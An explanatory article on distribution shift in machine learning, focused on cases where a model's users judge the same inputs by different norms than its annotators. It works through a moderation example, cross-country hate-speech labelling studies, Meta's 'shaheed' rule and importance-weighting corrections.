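# Distribution shift when a deployed model's users hold different norms from its training data

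## Three ways a new user population can differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. The standard guarantees of learning theory assume there is no such mismatch. Roughly, if a developer draws enough training examples at random from some distribution, then with high probability the model's error on those examples is close to its error on new examples from the same distribution. The guarantee no longer applies when the new examples come from a different distribution. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on a person's work email and then used on their private email, where it may discard personal messages because they look so different from office correspondence.

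In the spam case, the messages have changed, but the mailbox owner still has the same idea of what spam is. The problem is harder when the new users disagree with the old ones about the right answer. Suppose a moderation model learns from annotators who consider a certain kind of sarcastic joke hateful, and a platform then deploys it among people who consider the same joke ordinary teasing. The model is now wrong about most of these jokes, even though their wording hasn't changed.

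A model's source population is the people whose inputs and judgements it learned from, and its target population is the people who use it after deployment. The two may be residents of different countries, or members of one online community at different dates. A label is the answer attached to an input. For some tasks it hardly matters who supplies the label, since nearly everyone agrees on whether a photograph shows a cat. But whether a post is hateful, whether a request is polite, or which of two chatbot replies is better depends on the person judging, and no independent measurement can settle it. A label in such a task records the judgement of someone from a particular population.

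Members of a population also disagree with each other, so the population's norm is best written as P(Y|X), the probability that a member gives label Y to input X. If P(hateful|X) is 0.7 for some post, seven in ten members call it hateful. The other three disagree, and would still disagree after reading the post more carefully.

The same notation covers AI assistants. X is a user's prompt with two candidate replies, and Y is the reply that a person prefers. Developers train a reward model on many such comparisons to score replies, then tune the assistant towards replies that score well. The assistant's behaviour therefore reflects the norms of the people who made the comparisons.

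### Two factorisations and the shifts they define

Everything statistical about a population's inputs and labels is contained in the joint distribution P(X,Y), which splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) P(Y|X) corresponds to drawing a post and then asking someone to judge it. P(Y) P(X|Y) corresponds to drawing a label and then picking a post that carries it. The two products are equal by the rules of probability, so both descriptions are equally valid, but each suggests a different way to hold one factor fixed while the other changes.

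- Covariate shift: the inputs P(X) change, while the judgement of each input P(Y|X) stays the same. The new users post different things and judge them as the old users would have.
- Label shift: the label frequencies P(Y) change, while the inputs found under each label P(X|Y) stay the same. Hateful posts become more or less common, but they are the same sort of hateful posts.
- Conditional shift: the judgement of the same input P(Y|X) changes. This is what a difference in norms amounts to.

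Terminology for these shifts varies between papers. In *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, Michel (2021) uses "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X) when P(X) stays fixed. "Posterior drift" is another name for a change in P(Y|X). Some papers use "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y) instead. Below, "class-conditional shift" means a change in P(X|Y).

The definitions also overlap more than their names suggest. If P(X|Y) stays fixed and hateful posts become rarer, Bayes' rule forces P(Y|X) to move as well. For every post, the odds that it is hateful (the probability of "hateful" divided by the probability of "not hateful") change by one common factor w:

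target odds for X = w × source odds for X

w is the overall odds of a hateful post in the target population divided by the same odds in the source population. Label shift is therefore, strictly speaking, a special case of conditional shift in which a single number describes the change for all posts. A real change in norms need not be this uniform, and may affect how people label jokes about religion but not how they label other posts.

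Michel connects the choice between the two factorisations to cause and effect. Covariate shift is a natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as an illness causes its symptoms. On this view, judgements of norms mostly fit covariate shift, since the judge reads the post before deciding. Label shift could still fit if the label were something that caused the post, such as the author's hostility, but the label would then no longer be the readers' verdict.

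Domain adaptation adapts a model to a target population using labelled source data and few or no target labels. In their survey, Redko and colleagues define it as the case where the distribution changes but the task stays the same, and they count P(Y|X) as part of the task. So two populations with different norms present two different tasks, even if both are called "hate-speech detection". Their example of a changed task is switching from spam detection to hoax detection in the same mailbox. Anyone applying a domain-adaptation theorem to a new population should first check for this condition, because it may rule out the change they are worried about.

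Some condition is unavoidable, however, because no method can guarantee anything across all possible conditional shifts. Michel points out that in a binary task, the target population could reverse every source probability, mostly rejecting whatever the source population mostly accepts and vice versa. The inputs would be identical, but the source labels would be worse than no labels at all. This doesn't settle what a method can guarantee across milder shifts.

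### A moderation example with three kinds of post

A hypothetical platform illustrates how the shifts differ. It carries only three kinds of post, and a classifier decides whether to flag each kind as hateful.

| Kind of post | Source share of posts | Source probability of "hateful" | Share if only the inputs change | Probability if only the norm changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
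| Sarcastic joke | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary remark | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

An error is a disagreement between the classifier and a randomly chosen judge. Flagging a kind of post errs whenever the judge would have let it pass, and leaving it errs whenever the judge would have called it hateful. The best policy is thus to flag every kind whose probability exceeds one half. In the source population that means insults and jokes, and the error rate is

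0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11

The classifier flags 40% of posts and misclassifies 11%. No classifier whose only input is the kind of post can do better, because every error is a case where a judge disagrees with the majority of their own population.

Now let the shares change to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 while every judgement stays where it was. This is covariate shift. The error rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.18, because jokes, on which judges disagree most, have become half of all posts. Yet the same classifier remains the best one. Jokes still lie above one half and ordinary remarks below it, and a developer who collected a million labels from the new users would arrive at the same rule. (This relies on the classifier being free to treat each kind of post separately. A model too crude for that has to trade accuracy on one kind against accuracy on another, and then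 the shares do affect which model is best.)

If the shares return to their source values and only the judgement of jokes changes, from 0.7 to 0.2, the result is conditional shift. The source classifier still flags jokes, but four in five judges now disagree with the flag, so its error is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.21. A classifier that flagged only insults would have an error of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09.

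| | Source population | Only the inputs change | Only the norm changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the source classifier | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| Lowest possible error | 11% | 18% | 9% |
| Posts that the source classifier flags | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Posts that the population calls hateful | 35% | 46% | 25% |

The two error rates, 18% and 21%, are similar but require opposite responses. The classifier needs no correction after the change of inputs, but after the change of norm, 12 of the 21 percentage points of error are avoidable. Those 12 points all come from jokes that the target users mostly consider harmless.

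The flag rate is the more troubling row. A classifier's outputs depend only on its inputs, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of outputs does too. When only the norms differ, the flag rate therefore stays at 40%, and no other statistic computed from posts and flags alone changes either. An operator needs labels from the target population to see that the proportion of flagged posts which that population considers hateful has fallen from 80% to 55%. The covariate shift does not change the best rule, yet it raises the flag rate to 60%, which would set off any alarm based on that rate.

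Label frequencies are also an unreliable guide to the kind of shift. The share of hateful posts changes in both altered columns, to 46% and to 25%, but neither column is a case of label shift. When only the inputs change, jokes grow from 40% of hateful posts to 76%, so P(X|Y) has not stayed fixed. When only the norm changes, the odds that a joke is hateful fall from 7/3 to 1/4 while the odds for insults stay at 9, whereas label shift would multiply both by the same factor w. If w were one third, hateful posts would drop from 35% to about 15% of the total, and the probability of being hateful would fall to 0.75 for insults and 0.44 for jokes. The best classifier would stop flagging jokes here too, because their probability would be just below one half.

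### A changed mix of groups

The drop from 0.7 to 0.2 sounds as though people had changed their minds about jokes. It can come about without anyone doing so. A population is made of groups, and its norm is an average of theirs. If c stands for the group to which a judge belongs, then

P(Y|X) = sum over c of P(c|X) P(Y|X,c)

where P(c|X) is the probability that the person judging post X comes from group c, and P(Y|X,c) is that group's own norm. Suppose that one group calls sarcastic jokes hateful with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.1, and that the two agree about insults and ordinary remarks. In the source population six judges in seven come from the stricter group, which gives 6/7 × 0.8 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 0.7. In the target population the proportions are reversed, which gives 1/7 × 0.8 + 6/7 × 0.1 = 0.2. These are the figures in the table, with the same error of 21% and the same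 unchanged flag rate, although every single person holds the standard they held before.

Whether this counts as conditional shift depends on which variables the input includes. If the input is the post X alone, P(Y|X) has changed, so the shift is conditional. Once the input also includes c, P(Y|X,c) is constant and only the frequencies of the (X,c) pairs have changed, which makes it a covariate shift. This is one reason to give a model information about its user's background. Michel lists "sub-population shift" as a separate category for data that mix several domains in new proportions. Such a shift looks like conditional shift when the domains have different norms and nobody records which domain each example came from. If the domains share one norm, the new mix changes only the distribution of posts, which is covariate shift.

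The hidden variable may concern the author of a post instead of the person judging it. Michel traces changes in P(Y|X) to what Widmer and Kubat called an "unknown context" in 1996, and gives an example of each kind. Two professional translators with different educations may follow slightly different conventions, so they translate the same sentence differently and both translations count as correct. The missing context in this case is the translator's education. A word such as "queer" can be a term of abuse from an outsider and an ordinary word among people who have reclaimed it, so even human annotators find it difficult to decide whether a sentence containing it is toxic without knowing who is speaking. Careful records of annotators' backgrounds don't solve this second problem, because the missing context is about the speaker.

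Any change in norms can be described as a change in the mix of groups if the groups are defined finely enough, down to one judge on one afternoon. This description is informative only if c can be measured and each group's norm stays the same between source and target. The overall probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 are not enough to determine whether the norms stayed the same, because a uniform population that had grown more tolerant of sarcasm would produce the same two numbers. Distinguishing the two cases requires labels sorted by group. Annotators in different countries label the same posts differently, so country is one obvious candidate for c, though a crude one, since a country contains many groups.

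### Who uses the assistants, and who labels their training data

Applying the mixture formula to a real assistant requires knowing the make-up of both populations. A fair amount is known about the users. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and in the second quarter of 2026 use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa than in the rest of the world. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (updated October 2026) ranks countries by messages per person, so a small rich country can rank above a large one with many more users.

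Counts of people are a better guide to whose norms matter. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that nearly 90% of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada. Muppidi reported this estimate in *OpenAI’s International Conundrum*, when the service had nearly 900 million weekly users. India is the second-largest market after the United States. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users there, about an eighth of the worldwide total at the time, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*.

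The United States accounted for 21.6% of the use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in the company's *Economic Index Geography* from September 2025, so nearly four fifths of use took place elsewhere. Anthropic's *India Brief Economic Index* ranks India second, with 5.8% of use in a sample of about a million conversations from November 2025. These shares measure activity, not numbers of people. The users are not a cross-section of humanity, because use is concentrated in a few places even after adjusting for population. The top 20 countries accounted for 48% of per-capita use in Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report*, up from 45% in the previous report.

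Much less is public about the people who supply the judgements. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure. One point covers the workers behind a developer's five largest sources of new human-generated data: where they are located, how the developer pays them and what protections they have. OpenAI scored zero on this point in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's scoresheet in the Index, which covers its o3 model. The average score on the twelve points about acquiring data was 31%. OpenAI scored 8%, Anthropic 25% and Google 33%. IBM scored 100%, so disclosure is possible for a company in this business. A later document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, lists human-generated text among that model's training data, along with public, licensed and synthetic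 material.

OpenAI also scored zero for disclosing the instructions it gives to the people who produce its data. Knowing where those people live would not be enough without the instructions, because an annotator in Nairobi who follows a rulebook from San Francisco is partly applying the rulebook's norm. The P(Y|X) that a model learns from such labels may not match either city's.

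## How differently populations label the same input

The most direct way to observe conditional shift is to show the same posts to people in different countries and compare their labels. Every group labels the same posts, so P(X) cannot differ, and any systematic difference in the labels comes from P(Y|X).

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared how people in the United States, Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa label hate speech. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts in English. They took 980 from SBIC, an existing collection that comes mostly from American users, and added 150 from each of the other four countries. They found the added posts on Reddit and YouTube by searching for group names and slurs that local residents had suggested. Five people in each country labelled every post as hateful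 or not hateful, and the majority's choice became that country's label.

All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. One country disagreed with the other four on another 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the rest. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Lee and colleagues also compared these rates with an index of cultural distance based on surveys of national values. Countries further apart on the index agreed less (correlation -0.658, p = 0.039). But five countries make only ten pairs. The four pairs that include Singapore have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, while the other six are all below 0.5, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between Singapore and the other four countries. Of those four, South Africa is closest to Singapore on the index but agrees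 with it least.

### Separating norms from the noise of small panels

Error bounds for domain adaptation also use disagreement rates of this kind, so it matters how much of the disagreement comes from norms and how much from the size of the panels. On the hypothetical platform with three kinds of post, seven in ten members of the source population call a sarcastic joke hateful. A panel of five from that population will still judge the joke not hateful about 16% of the time, so two such panels disagree on 27% of jokes even though they share one norm. Insults and ordinary remarks rarely split a panel, and over all posts the two panels agree 94% of the time. If the second panel comes from the population where only two in ten object to jokes, agreement falls to 84%, but six of those 16 points of disagreement would be there even if both panels came from the source population.

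Lee and colleagues estimated this noise by pooling the 25 labels for each post, drawing two random groups of five regardless of country, and checking whether the two majorities matched. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random groups agreed on an average of 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Random groups therefore disagreed on 19% of posts, and the average pair of countries on 21.2%, a difference of only about two percentage points.

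Agreement varied widely between pairs of countries, however. Agreement between Australia and Britain was about three standard deviations above that of random groups. Between Britain and Singapore it was five standard deviations below, and between South Africa and Singapore more than eight below. Shuffling would almost never produce gaps that large, so chance does not explain them.

The random groups are an imperfect baseline because each one mixes people from all five countries, so the 19% already includes some national disagreement. Two panels from the same country would be better, but CREHate has only five labels per country for each post. The Australian and British panels, which disagree on 16.3% of posts, give a rough estimate of the minimum noise. Disagreement is about five percentage points higher than that for the average pair of countries, and about ten points higher between Singapore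 and South Africa. The ten-point figure probably overstates the national difference, because annotators in those two countries agreed less with their compatriots than annotators elsewhere did, which makes their majority labels less stable.

Another of the study's tests does not need a baseline. If two countries shared a norm, noise would produce about as many posts that only the first country calls hateful as posts that only the second does. Lee and colleagues compared these counts with a McNemar test and found a significant imbalance in eight of the ten pairs of countries. This is good evidence that the panels' norms differ, but the test would miss differences that cancel out, as when one country is stricter about jokes on religion and the other about jokes on race.

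It is less certain that nationality is the cause. The Americans came from one crowdsourcing platform, the Singaporeans from another and the remaining annotators from a third. People in their twenties made up 60% of the Singaporean panel and 73% of the South African panel, but only 3% of the American panel. Labels also differed significantly by race, gender and education. Annotators had instructions to think about how people of their nationality would see each post, so each label is partly a guess about what their compatriots would think.

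*Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) compared individual CREHate annotators instead of panels and found that two Singaporeans agree less often than a Singaporean and an American do. Agreement between individuals depends on how divided each population is as well as on how far apart their norms are, so this result isn't evidence against a Singaporean norm. For example, if 60% of Singaporeans and 90% of Americans call a post hateful, two Singaporeans agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and a Singaporean and an American agree with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, even though the norms differ by 30 points. Comparing majority votes would hide that difference, because both countries would label the post hateful.

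These rates of disagreement between countries are much higher than they would be on a platform where most posts are harmless, because Lee and colleagues wanted contested material. Two thirds of the posts they drew from SBIC are hateful by its original labels. For the country-specific posts, they collected two local opinions on each candidate and kept equal numbers with zero, one and two votes for "hateful", so a third of those posts had already divided two people from the same country.

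### Different standards or different understanding

At least one country disagreed with the others on 692 posts. Lee and colleagues sampled 400 of these, and two of the authors classified the likely reason for each disagreement. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, which includes sarcasm and wordplay, and 37.5% to subjectivity, which includes strong opinions on divisive topics and different tolerance for swearing. Sarcasm was the most common single reason. Another reason was missing background knowledge. For example, one comment mocks the repeal of Section 377A, Singapore's law against sex between men, and a reader who has never heard of the law would struggle to understand it.

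The authors inferred these explanations and did not ask the annotators. Still, the explanations suggest that P(Y|X) can differ between populations either because people understand a post differently or because they judge it by different standards. An Australian who misses a Singaporean joke might change the label once somebody explains it, but someone who gets the joke and finds it harmless will not. Both cases are conditional shift, and a classifier trained on the labels cannot tell them apart, but giving annotators better background information would remove only the misunderstandings. Agreement between countries was lower on the country-specific posts (76.2%) than on the mostly American ones (80.5%), as expected if outsiders lack context, though the selection of contested posts may also explain some of the gap.

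Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, extended the comparison to countries that do not share a language. They collected 300 memes with English captions, translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had two native speakers check each translation. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled the version in their own language.

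| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 English posts | 300 memes in five languages |
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Highest | 83.7% (Australia and Britain) | 78% (United States and Germany) |
| Lowest | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (United States and India) |
| Agreement between random groups of five | 81% | 79% |

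Agreement between the average pair of countries is five points lower than between the random groups here, compared with two points lower in CREHate. The share of memes that a panel called hateful ranged from 51% in the United States to 63% in China. Because the memes are the same apart from translation, that difference in P(Y) comes from the people judging them.

The Indian and American panels agreed least, differing on 33% of the memes. Indian annotators called 60% of the memes hateful and Americans 51%, so about 21% were hateful only to the Indian panel and 12% only to the American one. Random groups of annotators disagree on 21%, or roughly 10% in each direction. Noise could therefore account for most of the memes that only the American panel called hateful, but only about half of those that only the Indian panel did, which suggests that the Indian panel was mainly the stricter of the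 two.

Agreement also depended heavily on the category of meme, averaging 78% for religion, 77% for ethnicity, 75% for political issues, 69% for nationality and 61% for LGBTQ+ subjects. On the LGBTQ+ memes, the American and Chinese panels agreed only 42% of the time. That figure rests on few memes, because the category covers only one of the fifteen topics, transgender people. If it holds up, a single correction for overall strictness would not turn American labels into Chinese ones.

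Bui and colleagues recruited seven people who speak both Hindi and English and have ties to both India and the United States, and asked them to explain why the two countries' panels disagreed on certain memes. Sensitivity about minorities and differences in social norms made up 53.6% of the reasons, which seems to reflect different standards. Another 31% concerned historical or political context, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, which is closer to a difference in understanding. Language errors accounted for 5.2%, and ambiguity in the annotation for 10.3%.

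Labels can depend heavily on context. For example, only the German panel called another meme in the dataset hateful. Its caption, "just in time for new year in cologne", alludes to New Year's Eve 2015, when Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences. A bitter argument over refugees followed.

Bui and colleagues conclude that culture explains most of the disagreement, since their cultural reasons add up to 84.6%. This is hard to reconcile with their own random groups, which disagreed on 21% of memes, compared with 33% for the Americans and Indians. The seven bilinguals saw only memes that had divided the panels and had to explain why. People given that task can usually think of a cultural reason, even for a meme on which a different five annotators would have sided with the other country. The bilinguals' explanations are better evidence of which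 kinds of difference exist than of how often each kind occurs.

Populations also differ in what they infer from a sentence, even when offensiveness is not at issue. "I didn't leave a tip" implies that the speaker was unhappy with the service where tipping is customary, but implies very little where it is optional. To build a dataset of such cases, Huang and Yang (2023), in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, wrote 900 short premises with three possible conclusions each, mostly with the help of a language model. They asked workers in the United States and India how likely each conclusion was, and kept only the pairs of premise and conclusion on which at least three quarters of one national group agreed on a label. The two groups assigned different labels to about 30% of these pairs.

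As a control, Huang and Yang collected labels for 50 premises that are ambiguous for reasons unrelated to culture. The two groups' labels differed on only 10% of these, so ambiguity alone does not explain the 30%. But the researchers chose customs on which the two countries differ, so ordinary text would produce less disagreement.

One example comes from SNLI, a standard benchmark from 2015. A boy hits a ball with a bat while others watch, and the official label treats this as implying that he is playing baseball. That is a natural inference in the United States, but most people in India would think of cricket. The label therefore depends on where the annotator lives, even though few developers would consider the task subjective.

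### Which country's labels the models match

Lee and colleagues found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels in CREHate and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Noisier labels in Singapore could have caused this six-point gap, so they repeated the comparison on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed. The gap grew to about eight points, with accuracy of 95.3% for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore. The older GPT-3.5 matched British labels best and South African labels worst, with a difference of about three points.

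The tendency to match American labels was stronger in the image-and-text models of 2024. Bui and colleagues tested five of them in 50 combinations of model, meme language and input format, and 42 matched American labels best. With English memes, GPT-4o agreed with 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones.

There is less evidence on newer models, and the studies measure different things. Cai and Zafarani used GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, to predict how individual CREHate annotators would label a post, and it was right 71% of the time. Much smaller models that they fine-tuned on about 1,100 CREHate posts reached 76%, and the researchers' own method reached 77%. One person's label is harder to predict than a national majority, so these figures can't be used to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4. They suggest that a more capable model does not automatically reflect the norms of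 a particular set of annotators, although some of the small models' advantage may come from learning CREHate's definition of hate, which has little to do with culture. The overall score also doesn't show whether the gap between American and Singaporean labels has closed.

A model may also seem accurate in every country because the norms it states are general. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, gave GPT-4o the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States and had it write down the social norms in each. People from each country rated these norms as fairly accurate, at 3.8 or more on a five-point scale, and norms written by local people scored significantly higher only for China. But the raters found GPT-4o's norms less specific to the culture than those written by local people. Raters in any country will judge a rule accurate if nearly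 everyone accepts it, but such a rule doesn't help a model label the posts on which countries disagree.

Models also disagree with each other. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compares eight open models as judges of hate in English, Chinese and Malay comments from Singapore. The best, Phi-4, matched an independent manual check with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between models reached a kappa of only about 0.42. The paper therefore treats the total amount of hate in its data as undefined and relies on comparisons within the data. A platform that replaces one of these models with another could change the norm it enforces even if its users and their posts stay the same.

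### Meta's rule on the word "shaheed"

Meta's moderation of the Arabic word "shaheed" shows how a mismatch of norms can affect a working platform. Meta bans users from praising anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, which includes terrorists. It translated "shaheed" as "martyr", reasoned that calling someone a martyr in English is praise, and removed any post it found that used the word for a person on the list. It did not apply its usual exceptions for news reporting and neutral discussion. Meta estimated that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

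Meta asked the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation, whether to keep the rule. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) explains that speakers of Arabic and many other languages also use the word for people who die serving their country, for victims of violence or natural disasters, and as a given name. The Board describes one post that the rule would remove, a complaint about the condition of a local road named after a listed person, with the honorific included in the road's name.

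For such a post, Meta's rule in effect set the probability of "praise" to 1, whereas an Arabic-speaking reader would judge from the context. Routine audits against the policy would not have revealed the problem, because a reviewer who removed the road complaint had applied the policy correctly. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), reviewers' decisions also serve as training data for Meta's classifiers. A rule based on an English translation can therefore become the norm that a model learns for Arabic.

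After the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. But the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, so the sample excludes much of the material the rule was meant to remove. A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or relax it less. Some of them argued that terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers, and that this can attract recruits.

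The majority recommended in March 2024 that Meta remove such posts only if they break another rule or contain a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta tried the proposal on a sample of real posts and agreed in July 2024 to adopt it in full. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) compares March to August 2024, before the change, with October 2024 to April 2025, after it. The daily number of posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) repeats this figure as the effect of the new policy, but the comparison has no control group, and events in the region also affect how often people write about the dead.

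The Board had also asked Meta to publish its classifiers' accuracy in a form that allows comparison across languages or regions, but Meta declined. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the classifiers make more mistakes in Arabic than in English, or how closely they follow the new rule.

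## When users send different inputs: covariate shift and reweighting

In covariate shift, the posts change but the standards for judging them stay the same, whereas the comparisons of national panels kept the posts fixed and varied the judges. A standard correction is importance weighting, which needs no labels from the target population. It gives a labelled source example more influence the more often target users send inputs like it.

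### Deriving the weights

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the source population and q(x) its probability in the target population. Let e(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen judge disagrees with the classifier about x. The classifier's error in the target population is the sum of q(x) e(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

sum over x of q(x) e(x) = sum over x of p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × e(x)

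The right-hand side is an average over the source population, with each input weighted by q(x)/p(x). A developer can estimate this average from labelled source posts and train a model for the target population by minimising it. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed the method in 2000. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) gives the same identity for squared error, and the identity also holds for other loss functions.

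*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) sets out two conditions for reweighting. First, P(Y|X) must be the same in both populations, since otherwise e(x) is a different function on the left than on the right. Second, every input that target users send must have a nonzero probability of appearing in the source data.

Suppose a tenth of the target posts are jokes about a local law that no source post mentions. The weighted average leaves them out because no source example can represent them. The weights average 1 over the source data if the source covers everything that target users send, but here they would average 0.9. Developers often rescale the weights to average 1, which hides this sign of missing coverage.

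On the hypothetical platform with three kinds of post, the source classifier flags insults and jokes. The following calculation is for target users who post jokes more often but share the source norm.

| Kind of post | Source share | Target share | Weight | Probability of error | Source share × weight × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sarcastic joke | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
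| Ordinary remark | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.18, the true error in the target population. Without weights, the same labels give 11%.

Here the weights correct the error estimate but do not change which classifier is best. They matter more for a cruder model, such as a filter that can flag only one kind of post. In the source population, this filter errs on 19% of posts if it flags insults and 27% if it flags jokes, so a developer would choose to flag insults. In the target population, the error rates are 38% and 26%, so flagging jokes is better. The reweighted source labels reproduce the target error rates, so a developer using them would choose to flag jokes.

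Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, prove that if no weight exceeds B, the target error without reweighting is at most B times the source error. On the platform that gives 2.5 × 11% = 27.5%, well above the true 18%. They assume that each input has one correct label, so more data can bring the source error close to zero, and a developer who wants a target error of 1% can train until the source error is 1%/B. When judges disagree, more data cannot bring the source error below 11%, and the bound stays at 27.5%. The covariate shift assumption alone guarantees even less, and Redko and colleagues list several impossibility results for developers who have only unlabelled target inputs.

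### Estimating the weights with a classifier

A developer can count three kinds of post, but most real posts are unique, so p(x) and q(x) can't be estimated by counting. One solution is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If 1,000 unlabelled posts from each population include 200 source jokes and 500 target jokes, a well-trained classifier will assign a joke a probability of 5/7 of coming from the target population. The odds are 5 to 2, or 2.5, which is the weight for jokes.

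If the two samples differ in size, the developer multiplies the odds by the number of source posts divided by the number of target posts. If 2,000 of 10,000 source posts and 500 of 1,000 target posts are jokes, the odds that a joke came from the target sample are 0.25, and multiplying by 10 gives 2.5 again. The second classifier's training labels record only which sample each post came from, not whether anyone considers it hateful.

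### How large weights shrink the sample

Jokes supply a fifth of the source labels but half of the total weight. The weighted estimate therefore depends heavily on a small part of the data, and chance errors in that part matter more. The effective sample size measures this loss. As a share of the original sample of n examples, it is

(sum of the weights)² / (n × sum of the squared weights)

On the platform, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 6.25 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 1.57. The effective sample size is 1/1.57, or about 64%, of the original. Ten thousand source labels are roughly as informative as 6,400 labels from the target population, provided the two populations share a norm.

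The loss is much worse when inputs have many features. Maia Polo and Vicente show that the effective share of the sample is exp(−dλ²) for two normal distributions whose means differ by λ standard deviations on each of d independent features. If each feature differs by half a standard deviation, the effective share is 78% with one feature, 8% with ten, and about 45 in a million with forty. Language models represent a text with hundreds or thousands of features. These are correlated, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but small differences can add up in the same way.

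Knowing the exact weights does not solve the shortage of effective examples. Maia Polo and Vicente took ten datasets, added noise features to most of them, and split each so that the effective sample was below 1%. They kept the splits on which the shift did the most damage. Models trained with the true weights often did worse than models trained with weights estimated on a few selected features. The shortage apparently did more harm than errors in the weights.

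Dropping features can make P(Y|X) differ between the two populations, as they point out. Suppose both populations label 90% of jokes about religion and 50% of jokes about sport as hateful. If the source has equal numbers of each, the probability that a joke is labelled hateful is 0.7. If only 10% of the target's jokes are about religion and the rest are about sport, the probability is 0.54. For a model whose only feature is "joke", this is a conditional shift, even though both populations have the same standards.

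Developers can also cap large weights, or flatten all the weights by raising each to a power between 0 and 1. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which applies importance weighting to reward models, describes flattening as accepting some bias in return for less variance. Taking the square root of each weight on the platform raises the effective sample from 64% to 90%, but the estimated error, after rescaling, is 14% instead of the true 18%.

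Without such limits, a single training example can dominate the result, according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017). Error bounds for weighted training also require the average squared weight to be finite, which it often isn't in practice. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the weights are bounded or known exactly.

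### When the norm changes too

Now suppose that the target users post more jokes and also judge them differently, calling them hateful with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7. The source classifier's true error is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 43%, but the reweighted estimate is still 18%.

The reason is that the correct weight for a labelled example has two factors:

[q(x)/p(x)] × [target P(y|x) / source P(y|x)]

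Importance weighting on inputs uses the first factor and assumes that the second is 1. For a joke that a source judge labelled harmless, the second factor is 0.8/0.3, so the full weight should be 6.7 rather than 2.5. For a joke labelled hateful, it is 0.2/0.7, so the full weight should be 0.7. With these weights, the source data would yield the correct 43%. But calculating them requires knowing how target users label jokes, and that information is missing.

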